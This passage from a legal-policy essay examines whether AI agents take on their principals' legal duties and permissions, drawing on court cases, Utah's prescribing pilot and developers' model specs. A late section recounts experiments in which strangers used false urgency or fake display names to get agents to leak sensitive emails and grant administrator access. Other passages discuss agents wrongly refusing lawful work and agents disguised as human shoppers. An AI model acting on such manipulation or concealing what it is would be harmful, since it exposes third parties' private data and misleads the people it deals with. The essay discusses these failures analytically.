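The cost of testing depends on how many agents need it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would insist on testing agents used for surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, law enforcement and prisons, but they see little danger in an agent that designs leaflets for national parks. Once an agent is in use, a refusal need not cause a long delay either. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court noted that judges in one place had signed warrants by email within 15 minutes. Delay does more harm when an agent holds up something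 a person urgently needs, such as a disability payment, so an agent with legal doubts about such a case should quickly pass it to a human.

### Who decides what the agents think the law is

An error in one widely used model could spread to 1,000 police departments at once, as could a mistaken ruling that every agent followed. Correcting the model would fix the error in every department, so whoever can change how the model applies the law has a lot of power. Without legal limits, that power goes to the most senior officials. In a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, Rozenshtein argues that AI could apply the president's preferences directly to decisions throughout the executive branch, making such unified control feasible for the first time.

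In a related dispute, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prohibited the US Department of War from using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the department excluded Claude from its systems as a supply-chain risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the exclusion in September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November.

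The dispute was about a company's right to forbid uses that might be lawful, so an agent that followed only the law would not have broken the department's terms. But those terms don't specify who decides what is lawful. Federal agencies have bought people's phone location data from brokers without a warrant, reasoning that the Fourth Amendment doesn't cover purchases. If an agent interpreted the law differently and refused to analyse the data, the department would say the agent was blocking a lawful use.

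The court's reasoning could make that refusal a problem for the developer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges read the supply-chain statute to cover a company that manipulates its product to deny the government a function, even with good intentions. They treated Anthropic's training of new versions as a way of doing this, and wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A company that trains a model to refuse warrantless searches also shapes what the model will do, though the court did not decide such a case. Judge Henderson dissented and would have limited the statute to subversive and deceptive acts. But a law-following agent will sometimes not work as the government wants, which was a worry Judge Katsas raised about Anthropic's model at the hearing, according to Bloomberg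 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026). He has a point about who should make the rules, but that doesn't mean the department should make them alone. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if they follow the law, and that Congress specify what this means and how to test it. An agent's refusal would then be based on a statute, and the developer would be doing what Congress had asked. Congress would still have to decide whose interpretation applies when the statute is unclear.

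### The law of war

The law of war places most of its duties on countries and the people who fight for them, so a weapon has no duties of its own. According to Lawfare, many countries have endorsed a declaration that military use of AI must comply with their obligations under this law. The law of war mainly regulates how armies use weapons. The International Court of Justice held that the legality of nuclear weapons depends mostly on the circumstances of their use. Some weapons are unlawful by design, such as biological weapons, whose effects cannot be limited to soldiers. Countries must review new weapons before deploying them, and consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use.

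The workshop proceedings suggest that legal limits belong in a military agent's design when rules about its use cannot ensure compliance. Such rules may often fall short, because commanders can supervise an autonomous agent only loosely and cannot always predict what it will do. On this account, the country still holds the legal duty and meets it by building the limits into the agent. The agent needs only the rules that apply to its task. One that selects targets needs the rules on attacks, for example, while the people who buy weapons remain responsible for reviewing new ones.

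Those rules are hard to apply. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and nobody has a formula for weighing the two. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting becomes a lawful target, but many countries consider "direct part" largely undefinable. An agent will kill civilians if it is too permissive, and may leave its own side's soldiers undefended if it is too cautious.

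An enemy could also exploit a fixed limit. If an agent could never fire on a vehicle marked with a red cross, the enemy might illegally paint red crosses on its ammunition trucks. In their 2026 agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask how far designers should build in limits that commanders cannot easily override. For a rule that depends on disputed facts, such as what a truck is carrying, it seems better to let a commander override the agent, provided the system records her name and reasons. Unlike the agent, she can be tried for a war crime if she knew the truck was an ambulance.

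## Licences, permissions and exemptions

Legal status brings permissions as well as duties. A soldier who kills an enemy soldier in battle usually commits no crime, while a civilian who did the same could be tried for murder. Doctors may prescribe drugs, and customers may log in to accounts that nobody else may open. If an AI agent takes on its principal's duties, someone has to decide whether it also takes on the permissions. A hospital's records agent with only a passer-by's permissions would not be allowed to open a patient's chart.

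### Privileges and immunities of human agents

The *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), the predecessor of the current *Restatement*, allows a human agent to do something that would otherwise be a tort if her principal has a privilege to have an agent do it and has authorized her (section 345). A farmer with a right of way across a neighbour's field can send a farmhand along it with a load of hay, and the farmhand does not trespass. But if the neighbour has invited only the farmer to swim in his pond, the farmer can't send the farmhand instead.

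Under section 347, an agent does not share the principal's immunities. Unlike a privilege, an immunity does not make an act lawful. The Supreme Court's decision in *Lewis v. Clarke* (2017) is consistent with this rule. William Clarke was driving customers home from the Mohegan tribe's casino when he hit the Lewises' car on a Connecticut motorway. The Lewises could not have sued the tribe without its consent, but the Court let them sue Clarke, even though the tribe had promised to pay any damages for him.

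A privilege also covers only what the job requires. A search warrant lets police enter a home, and they can bring a locksmith if they need one. In *Wilson v. Layne* (1999), officers with an arrest warrant brought a newspaper reporter and a photographer into a couple's home in Maryland. The Supreme Court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment because the journalists were not helping to carry out the warrant.

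Section 345 is easy to apply to AI agents when the permission belongs to the principal and the principal may share it. If the farmer sends a driverless tractor along the right of way, it doesn't matter whether the tractor has a privilege of its own. The immunity rule matters less, since nobody can sue an AI agent, but its reasoning is still relevant to design because a principal's protection from lawsuits, such as official immunity, doesn't make an instruction lawful.

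### Shopping with the user's permission

Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity concerns an AI agent that entered Amazon's site with its users' permission but without Amazon's. The agent, called the Assistant, is part of Perplexity's Comet browser, which runs on the user's own computer. As Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains, when a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of intentionally evading its efforts to identify the agent. Amazon sued the following month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which forbids people to access computers without authorization.

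Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon in March 2026. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had obtained. She followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company collecting data from Facebook accounts needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. The Ninth Circuit compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can ban him despite the friend's permission.

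The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on August 4, calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so the court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the Assistant's help. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make users criminally liable merely for asking an agent to shop for them.

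The court avoided deciding whether the user's permission covers her agent, although its ruling may seem to settle the question. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court never decided whether anyone had acted without authorization. If only the user enters the account, nobody else needs permission. The result might be different if the same agent ran on Perplexity's servers and contacted Amazon from there, so Wilson Sonsini advises operators to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other companies' websites. As with health records, the law may treat the same errand differently depending on whose computer the agent runs on.

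In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu (2026) proposes asking instead whose task the agent is carrying out. While that task is the user's, the agent's provider would be presumed to inherit her authorization to enter the account. The provider would lose that protection if it used her login for its own purposes. If she asked the agent to reorder printer ink, for example, it could look up her last order and pay with her saved card, but it could not copy three years of her purchases to train a shopping model. She may read all of those orders herself, so the inherited permission is narrower than hers. Similarly, the reporter in *Wilson* could not rely on the officers' warrant.

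Wu relies on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because his department's policy limited his reasons for searching the database but not his access to it. Wu thinks Amazon's objection is similar, since the user's password still works and Amazon objects only to her choice of software. This is a persuasive reason not to treat the agent's visit as hacking, but a less persuasive reason to make Amazon admit the agent. The bank in the court's example also objected to how the visitor came in, and it could surely turn him away without proving a crime.

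Amazon can also turn to contract law. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its ruling did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court left the August ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on September 21, a day after it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorized AI agent's access broke the conditions they had accepted as customers. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) describes both moves as relying on contract law instead of hacking law.

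So the shopper's permission comes with conditions, and an agent that relies on it can't sensibly ignore them. If Amazon's terms forbid her to send an agent, the agent should tell her before logging in, because Amazon might close her account. She could then decide whether to take the risk, as with other ordinary contracts. Disguising the agent as a human shopper is harder to defend, since she may never learn that it is happening. Wu sees disguise as a way to finish the user's task, and doesn't think the provider should lose the user's authorization because of it. But permission to collect a parcel doesn't give a human assistant permission to lie about who she is.

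### A lawyer's confidential helper

Attorney-client privilege normally lets clients keep secret what they tell their lawyers in confidence to get legal advice. They usually lose this protection if they share the same information with an outsider. But in *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court held that the privilege could also cover what a client told an accountant employed by a tax law firm, if the accountant was helping the lawyer to understand the client's affairs. The court compared the accountant to an interpreter.

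Bradley Heppner, a criminal defendant in New York, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write documents about his case and then sent them to his lawyers. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff held that prosecutors could obtain the documents. Heppner's lawyers had not directed him to use Claude, which they confirmed, according to Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026). For the same reason, Rakoff denied the documents the separate protection for work done to prepare a case.

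Citing *Kovel*, Rakoff also wrote that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like "a highly trained professional who may act as a lawyer's agent" (quoted in the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*). The remark was tentative and decided nothing, but it closely resembles the delegated-function view. On that reasoning, Heppner could have typed the same questions into the same chatbot and received different legal protection, because Claude would have been doing part of a lawyer's work.

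In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the ruling flawed and think it threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. They ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would keep the privilege. This is a good challenge because *Kovel* relied on the comparison to an interpreter. A client who speaks no English may need a translator to write her first email to a lawyer, before any lawyer could direct her to use one. But she would be using the software to reach her lawyer, whereas Heppner used Claude to work on his case by himself and told his lawyers afterwards. A court could therefore protect her use of the translator without protecting his use of Claude.

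Courts don't yet agree even on the second. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts *Heppner* with a Michigan ruling from the same year about a self-represented litigant who used ChatGPT. It adds that *Heppner* left open whether a private AI tool, or a provider with a different privacy policy, would change the analysis.

Privacy terms matter because the privilege exists to protect confidences, and a helper who is free to pass them on defeats that purpose. The privilege extends to a lawyer's human secretary, and the lawyer must make sure the secretary keeps clients' secrets. If the privilege covered an AI agent whose provider could publish the conversation, the agent would have the benefit without the duty that justifies it. A law firm that wants the protection should therefore choose a provider whose contract forbids disclosure, and have a lawyer direct the agent's work.

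### Whose licence supports the prescription

In January 2026 Utah let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, if a licensed provider had prescribed the drug before. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the system prescribes by itself and reviewers sample about 10 percent. A leading concern it lists is that the AI would be practising medicine, which the law reserves for licensed professionals.

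In the first stage, the AI system drafts the renewal and the reviewing physician's licence can cover it as usual. Later, most renewals go to the pharmacy without a doctor's review. The provider who first prescribed the drug had a licence, but he didn't decide that the patient should keep taking it. His licence could cover the renewal only if the law let him take responsibility for a decision he hadn't made. The problem would be greater if a state let such a system issue first prescriptions, for example for an acne cream, because no licensed person would have chosen the drug.

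The pilot depends on a regulatory mitigation agreement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, such an agreement adjusts how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, and the office cannot grant one without the agency that regulates the industry. The office's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) runs for 12 months and includes the state's professional licensing division as a party. This is closer to giving the product its own temporary permission than to lending it a doctor's licence.

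The staged review seems the right approach because it tests the software itself. A medical licence certifies that a particular person passed the exams and completed the training, and a doctor's exam results don't show whether software can tell when a patient should stop taking a drug. An agent's success with blood pressure drugs would be little evidence of how well it would handle diabetes drugs, so its permission should cover only what was tested.

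Utah's Medical Licensing Board, unconvinced that the tests are strict enough, strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot on April 20, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent the next day, records that 11 of the 14 members signed the letter. They objected to the pilot's permission to operate. Neither side would want the software to be excused from any of a doctor's duties, such as asking whether a patient has become pregnant before renewing a drug.

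### Principals the law exempts

An exemption works like a permission granted for being small, private or religious. The federal ban on age discrimination covers employers with at least 20 employees, and the ban on race and sex discrimination covers those with at least 15. A bakery with twelve employees can therefore tell its AI agent to rank older applicants lower without breaking either law, although many states have stricter rules.

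On the extension view, the bakery's agent has no federal duty to refuse, because the bakery has none to pass on. The delegated-function view is less clear, because if the duty attaches to the work of hiring, the bakery's size shouldn't matter. But the age statute covers agents of "such a person", meaning an employer large enough to be covered, so a company that screens applicants for the bakery probably has no duty under it either. California's law can bind a screening company that does regulated work even if its customer has no duty there. Anyone who wants duties to follow the work therefore has to check how each statute defines the work and the employer.

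The older *Restatement* gives some support for passing exemptions on. Under Section 347, if an employer owes someone no duty of care, or a reduced one, because of their relationship, an employee doing the employer's work generally owes no more. If a landowner owes a trespasser little care, his gardener generally owes no more than that. The rule covers carelessness, not discrimination, but its rationale applies more widely, since many exemptions would be nearly useless if helpers couldn't share them. For example, federal law lets religious organizations prefer employees of their own faith. If a screening agent had to ignore that exemption, a Catholic school could use it only by reading every application itself.

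The reason for an exemption can also disappear when an agent does the work. Small employers are exempted partly to spare them the cost of learning and following complicated rules. An agent that already ranks applicants without using age for a large employer can do the same for a bakery at almost no extra cost. That is an argument for Congress to lower the number of employees at which the law applies. Until it does, an agent that refuses on legal grounds to use age for the bakery would be enforcing a rule that doesn't exist. Its developer is still free to make it refuse, because the exemption protects the bakery from lawsuits but doesn't give it a right to the developer's help.

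Wrongly assuming an exemption also does more harm than wrongly assuming that a ban applies. The age statute counts employees over at least 20 weeks of the current or previous year, so a growing bakery can become subject to it without anyone noticing. If the agent wrongly treats the bakery as exempt, a 58-year-old applicant loses a job, whereas the opposite mistake only stops the bakery from discriminating by age. When the agent doesn't know the headcount, it should assume that the ban applies or ask.

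Assuming the duty by default would be a worse policy for constitutional limits. An agent that applied the First Amendment to everyone would refuse to delete political comments from a family's web page, and leave abuse there because its author had a political opinion. An official, however, can't escape these limits by hiring a private helper, as the prison surgeon's case showed.

### Must permissions travel with duties?

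One argument for giving an agent its principal's permissions as well as its duties is that the agent's acts count as the principal's. The Ninth Circuit's *4.8 Act of Agent is Act of Principal*, a model jury instruction, treats anything an agent does within the scope of its authority as the principal's own act. If the hospital's AI agent reads a chart, the hospital has read it. It would be odd to judge that act by the hospital's duty of confidentiality but not by its permission to use the chart. An agent that inherited only the duties could also be unable to fulfil them. The hospital must give patients copies of their records on request, and an agent can't do that if it isn't allowed to open them.

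Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* applies similar reasoning to constitutional rights. It discusses a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in a 2024 social media case: if a platform's owners let an AI tool decide which posts are hateful, are its choices protected as free speech, as theirs would be? Hyperdimensional argues that an AI model has no rights of its own, so its actions are an extension of its user's rights, and the user is responsible for them. The owners would thus have free-speech protection for the tool's choices and also be responsible for them. This is attractive because they could not claim the agent's speech as their own when the government objects and then disown it when a victim sues.

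A simpler argument also appeals to fairness, holding that whoever takes on the burdens of a position should have its benefits. This has some force for a human agent. A nurse who faces a doctor's liability could reasonably ask for a doctor's authority and pay. An AI agent has no such complaint, because it neither benefits from permissions nor is burdened by duties. Any unfairness would have to be to its principal, but a doctor whose software may not prescribe still has his own licence to prescribe.

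One argument against giving an AI agent a person's licences along with their duties is that imposing the duties and withholding the licences can protect the same people. The duty to check for dangerous drug interactions protects patients, and so does the rule against unlicensed prescribing. Patients get both protections if the agent has the duty but not the licence. Attributing the agent's actions to the person it acts for doesn't overcome this argument. If a doctor tells his receptionist to choose a patient's antibiotics, the law can hold him responsible for her choice without treating it as a licensed doctor's decision.

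But this argument doesn't apply to every permission. Amazon gives a shopper access to her account because it is hers, not because she passed a test. Whether a permission should pass to an agent depends on why the law limits it to certain people. If the reason is that something belongs to them, or is theirs to use, an agent acting for them can normally use it too. If the reason is their personal competence, the agent needs a test of its own.

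Permissions therefore seem to bring duties with them more than duties bring permissions. A principal who uses a permission through an agent should make the agent keep the duties attached to it. The hospital may open its patients' charts on the understanding that it keeps them confidential, so an agent that opens them for the hospital should keep them confidential too. But an agent can have a duty without the permission that usually accompanies it. For example, it may have to warn of a drug interaction without being allowed to prescribe an alternative.

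The three views are about duties, so none of them strictly implies anything about permissions. The table extends each view to permissions in the most natural way.

| Permission | Extension view | Separate-helper view | Delegated-function view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a shopper's account | Passes to the agent, with the shopper's conditions | The agent may need the website's permission as well as hers | Passes only for the errand she assigned |
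| Sharing a lawyer's privilege | Passes to an agent working for the lawyer | Doesn't pass, because the agent is an outsider | Passes if the lawyer directs the agent to help with legal advice |
| Prescribing drugs | Would pass if permissions simply followed duties | Doesn't pass | Passes only if the law lets a doctor delegate the decision |
| Using a small employer's exemption | Passes to the agent | Makes no difference, because the agent never had an employer's duty | Depends on whether the statute ties the duty to the employer's size |

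Defenders of the extension view can answer the objection from the prescribing case without giving up the view. Doctors generally have a duty not to help unlicensed people practise medicine. If an AI agent had all of its doctor's duties that bear on the task, it would have this one too, so it would have to leave the prescribing decision to the doctor unless the state had approved the agent to prescribe.

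## Whether an AI agent can identify and keep these duties

An AI agent can't keep a status duty until it discovers that it has one. A hospital clerk usually knows that she works for a hospital, but an AI agent may begin a task with only a line of instructions, a login and a few files. Copies of the same model may be working for a florist and a police department at that moment.

### Five steps

Suppose a ward clerk tells a records agent to send Maria Lopez's chart to a Dr Chen. To keep its principal's status duties, the agent would have to:

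1. identify its principal;
2. gather evidence of the principal's status;
3. find the duties that come with that status;
4. decide whether the task falls under any of them;
5. act, ask or refuse.

The agent's principal is the hospital, not the clerk who typed the instruction. The hospital's letterhead and its contract with the agent's vendor are good evidence that the health privacy rules cover it. Those rules let the hospital send a chart without the patient's written authorization to a doctor who is treating her, so whether the agent should send Lopez's chart depends on whether Dr Chen is treating her. If a referral letter in the file names him, the agent should send it. If he is a life insurer's medical adviser, the agent should refuse unless Lopez has signed an authorization. If the file doesn't show whether he is treating her, the agent should ask.

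The third step includes working out which jurisdiction's law applies. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an agent could use location data, contracts that name the governing law, and a regularly updated database of each jurisdiction's rules. Knowing the law is probably easier than knowing the facts of the case. The strongest current models can explain health privacy law better than most clerks can, but they would still need to find out who Dr Chen is.

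If an agent gets each of the five steps right 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77 percent of the time. Some errors do no harm, because many tasks are lawful whoever the principal is. Still, a design with fewer steps has an advantage, and the three views differ in how many steps they require.

| Step | Extension view | Separate-helper view | Delegated-function view |
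|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the principal | Always | Rarely | When the rule depends on whom the work is for |
| Gather evidence of its status | Always | No, though the agent must notice facts that show it would be helping with a crime | When the rule has conditions, such as a minimum number of employees |
| Find the duties | Every duty of the principal that could bear on the task | A short, fixed list | Those attached to this kind of work |
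| Decide whether the task falls under them | Yes | Yes | Yes, including whether the agent is doing the regulated work or only supplying a tool |
| Act, ask or refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People can do much of this work before the agent starts. A hospital that installs a records agent can use the agent's standing instructions to identify itself as a hospital, name its state, and include a lawyer's list of the duties that matter for records. The agent then has only the last two steps to do for each task, and the extension view is little harder to follow than the delegated-function view. But the list will go out of date. For example, if a former patient sues, someone has to tell the agent to stop deleting old emails.

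A general-purpose assistant that anyone can open in a browser has no such preparation. It might help a landlord write to a tenant and, minutes later, a nurse write to a patient, and neither may mention their job. The extension view is hardest to follow in these cases, and the separate-helper view has its best practical argument here.

### What the errors cost

Suppose a hospital's agent handles 10,000 record-sharing tasks a year, and 200 of them are unlawful because of the hospital's status. The agent catches 90 percent of those and wrongly refuses 3 percent of the other 9,800. It therefore stops 180 unlawful disclosures, misses 20 and blocks 294 lawful tasks. Only 38 percent of its refusals are correct, so staff may look for ways to bypass it.

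Now suppose the hospital uses an agent bound only by general law. In 40 of the 200 unlawful tasks, the instruction itself shows that someone is knowingly committing a crime. The agent catches 90 percent of those 40 and, because it has less to look for, wrongly refuses only 0.5 percent of the lawful tasks. It stops 36 disclosures, lets 164 through and blocks 49 lawful tasks.

The first agent stops 144 more unlawful disclosures than the second but also blocks 245 more lawful tasks, or about 1.7 for each extra disclosure it stops. That seems a good trade if the blocked tasks are mostly routine reports that can wait a day, but a worse one if they include summaries that a patient's new doctor needs that afternoon.

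Asking is usually better than refusing. If the first agent sends all 474 doubtful tasks to a privacy officer who spends five minutes on each, she will need about 40 hours a year. If she decides 95 percent of them correctly, the hospital stops 171 unlawful disclosures and blocks about 15 lawful tasks. Compared with refusing all 474, this lets through nine more unlawful disclosures and about 279 more lawful tasks. But it works only if the question goes to the right person. If it goes back to the manager who gave the instruction, and he approves everything, all 200 unlawful disclosures go out.

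The 90 percent figure also overstates how safe the agent is when people can retry a refused request. A manager who rewords an unlawful request and submits it three times has a 27 percent chance of getting it through at least once, if the attempts are independent. The hospital's system should therefore keep a record of refusals and show it to the agent when a similar request arrives.

### Several principals

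The steps so far assume that the agent has one principal. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails. Agency law treats each relationship, even within a large organization, as one between a person who delegates and a person who acts. But several parties shape what an AI agent does: one company trains the model, another may host it, a third builds the agent around it, and the user tells it what to do. Cheong and colleagues conclude that it is unclear who "the principal" is, and that none of these parties alone fits the legal role of agent.

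They are mainly concerned with loyalty, since an agent that has to follow its provider's rules can't be wholly loyal to its user. Status duties pose a difficulty because these parties have different legal positions. Suppose a software company builds a scheduling agent on another company's model and sells it to a clinic, whose patients use it to book appointments. The health privacy rules bind the clinic directly, and some of them bind the software company as the clinic's business associate. They don't bind the patient. The model's developer may have no duties under them if it never handles patients' information.

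The person instructing an AI agent is not always its principal. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the same paper, gives the example of a traveller who asks Alaska Airlines' AI agent to book her a seat from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300. She is at best a third party dealing with the airline, so the agent should observe the airline's duties towards her, such as the US rule that an advertised fare must include taxes. A designer who assumed the user was the principal would instead give the agent a passenger's duties, which include almost nothing about fares.

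A workable rule is to ask whom the agent is acting for each time it acts. When the scheduling agent moves a patient's appointment, it acts for the clinic, so the clinic's duties apply. If the software company has the same agent copy the conversation to improve its product, the agent is acting for the software company, and the question is whether a business associate may do that. The agent's duties can therefore change in the middle of a conversation. This is awkward, but an accountant with two clients has to make similar distinctions.

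The parties' duties will sometimes conflict. Two prohibitions rarely do, because the agent can satisfy both by refusing. A duty to act is harder to reconcile with a prohibition. For example, a patient may tell the scheduling agent to erase her record when the law requires the clinic to keep it. The agent handles the record for the clinic, so it should keep the record and tell her why.

### Agents that hire other agents

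An AI agent given a large task may divide it among sub-agents, which are other AI agents that it directs. Human agents also use sub-agents, and *Agents Aren't Agents* considers whether the law on human sub-agents could cover AI agents. Its example is a literary agency, LitAI, whose AI agents pitch novels to publishers. A human sub-agent is answerable to the author as well as to the agency, and must put the author's interests above the agency's. The AI agents meet neither condition, because they have nothing to pay damages with and the agency's instructions override the author's. The paper concludes that LitAI itself would have to be the author's agent and take full responsibility for what its software does.

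That settles who is liable to the author, but not how a sub-agent would learn of a status duty. Suppose the hospital's main agent knows it works for a hospital and tells a sub-agent to "email this spreadsheet to this address". The sub-agent may see names and diagnosis codes but no mention of a hospital, so it could go through all five steps carefully and still find no duty.

The obvious remedy is for each agent to pass on the principal's identity and relevant duties along with the work. US health privacy law already requires something like this of businesses. If a billing company hires a subcontractor to handle a hospital's patient information, the subcontractor becomes a business associate under that law, as the billing company already is, and the billing company must have a contract requiring the subcontractor to protect the information.

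*Law at the Speed of AI* points out that the protocols agents currently use to communicate can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it legal authority. The paper proposes a registry that ties every agent to an identified legal person, together with machine-readable legal terms that the system checks when the agent acts. Such a registry would make it much easier to identify the person an agent acts for. It would help determine that person's duties only if it also recorded that the person is, say, a debt collector or a listed company, and somebody kept those entries correct.

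### Hidden and invented status

Principals also have reasons to mislead an agent. A clinic could try to avoid a duty by telling the agent that it runs a mailing-list business. Someone else could try to gain a permission by falsely claiming to be a doctor who needs a patient's chart.

AI agents have been easy to fool in the second way. Cheong and colleagues recount experiments by Shapira and colleagues (2026) in which someone other than an agent's owner described a request as urgent, and the agent disclosed 124 emails, which contained social security numbers, bank details and medical records. In another case, someone obtained an administrator's access by using a false display name in a new chat channel. One agent recognized that it should consult its owner before following a stranger's request, but followed the request anyway. The last failure is the most worrying because the agent had got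 the earlier steps right.

Cheong and colleagues trace these failures partly to how models work. A model reads its owner's instructions, a stranger's message and the text of a web page as one stream, and cannot verify by itself who wrote each part. Other software can help. For example, a hospital can have its login system confirm that a request came from a nurse's account, and block the agent from opening charts for anyone else, so the agent doesn't have to judge whether a display name is genuine. But a login doesn't show what the nurse intends to do with the chart, so the agent would still have to decide whether the request is lawful.

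An agent should decide how much proof of a user's status to require based on what that status would change. If a user says she runs a clinic and wants help keeping patients' details private, the agent can accept her claim because little goes wrong if it is false. If a user says she is a doctor and asks for someone else's chart, the agent should require evidence from outside the conversation. It should also require such evidence for a claim that would remove a duty, such as a debt collector's claim to be the original creditor. Some of these claims are easy to check because medical licences and stock exchange listings are public.

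Hidden status is harder to identify because the agent has to suspect something nobody has mentioned. A mailing-list business whose contacts all have diagnosis codes is probably connected with health care, and the agent should ask. But a developer shouldn't make the agent ask every user about their job. Most people who want help with a letter have no relevant status, and collecting such details creates its own privacy problem. A reasonable standard would be for the agent to follow up on what it has already seen during its task, without searching further. The principal is at fault if they lie well enough to deceive a careful human assistant.

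### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document about how they want their models to behave. Both companies have had to say something about the law, though neither sets out to choose between the three views.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to what people intend. The Spec ranks the parties who give instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

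The firmest rules in OpenAI's Model Spec are at root level, where neither developers nor users can change them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that the new text puts more emphasis at this level than the old on preventing models from "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws". He thinks this is a change for the worse, because the old text put more weight on preventing physical harm. The February 2025 version already included a rule that the model comply with applicable laws, as Mowshowitz noted at the time in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

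The word "applicable" leaves open whose duties count. No law yet applies to the AI agent itself, so the rule must refer to law that applies to somebody else, or would apply to a human. That somebody could be OpenAI, since one goal of its *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) was to protect the company's "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. An agent that avoided only what could get its developer into trouble would fit none of the three views, because the developer is usually neither the principal nor an ordinary outsider. Such an agent might mark down older applicants if only the employer was likely to be sued.

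The emphasis on private information suggests another approach, turning a status duty into a rule that the agent follows for everyone. An agent that never exposed people's private information would refuse to send the patient list whether or not it worked for a hospital, so it could skip the first three steps. But it would also block more lawful tasks. For example, a woman who asks her assistant to email her father's diagnosis to her brother usually breaks no health privacy law. OpenAI's rule presumably allows such cases, but then the model needs another way to distinguish them from disclosures it should refuse, and the sender's position is one of the most useful.

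Under the revised Spec, models should also act with care, which includes following relevant professional norms, Newsroom America reports. A model doing a records clerk's work should therefore behave somewhat like a good records clerk, which is close to the delegated-function view. But a principal can override much of the Spec's guidance, and the principals most likely to tell a model to ignore a professional norm are those who want to break it. So the Spec's firm rules are closest to the separate-helper view, with privacy added, while its guidance on care is closer to the delegated-function view.

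Mowshowitz also notes a new passage under which the model should not get round restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. This is useful whichever view the designer adopts, because the main agent couldn't avoid a ban on sending the spreadsheet by having a less well-informed sub-agent send it.

Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models with the rules of action in OpenAI's document, and thinks the gap has widened. The original 2023 constitution borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but the revised one doesn't incorporate such texts, as Kolt and colleagues note.

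In its revised constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position. This includes following the relevant laws, standards and procedures. This approach resembles the delegated-function view, because what a conscientious professional would do depends on the job. A good recruiter knows about the ban on age discrimination and observes it, even where it doesn't bind her personally.

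Anthropic also says Claude should refuse to help a business take clearly illegal actions against its own users, including unauthorized data collection, illegal discrimination and breaches of consumer protection law, even if the business instructs it to. Many of those laws bind only businesses, so Claude is meant to observe its principal's duties here, which is the closest either document comes to the extension view.

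That protection covers users, but a status duty often protects other people. In the hospital case, the manager is the user and the patients never deal with Claude. The patients have to rely on the professional standard and on Claude's general concern for other people. Both would probably lead Claude to refuse, but neither is as definite as the rule about users.

### Whether models keep the rules

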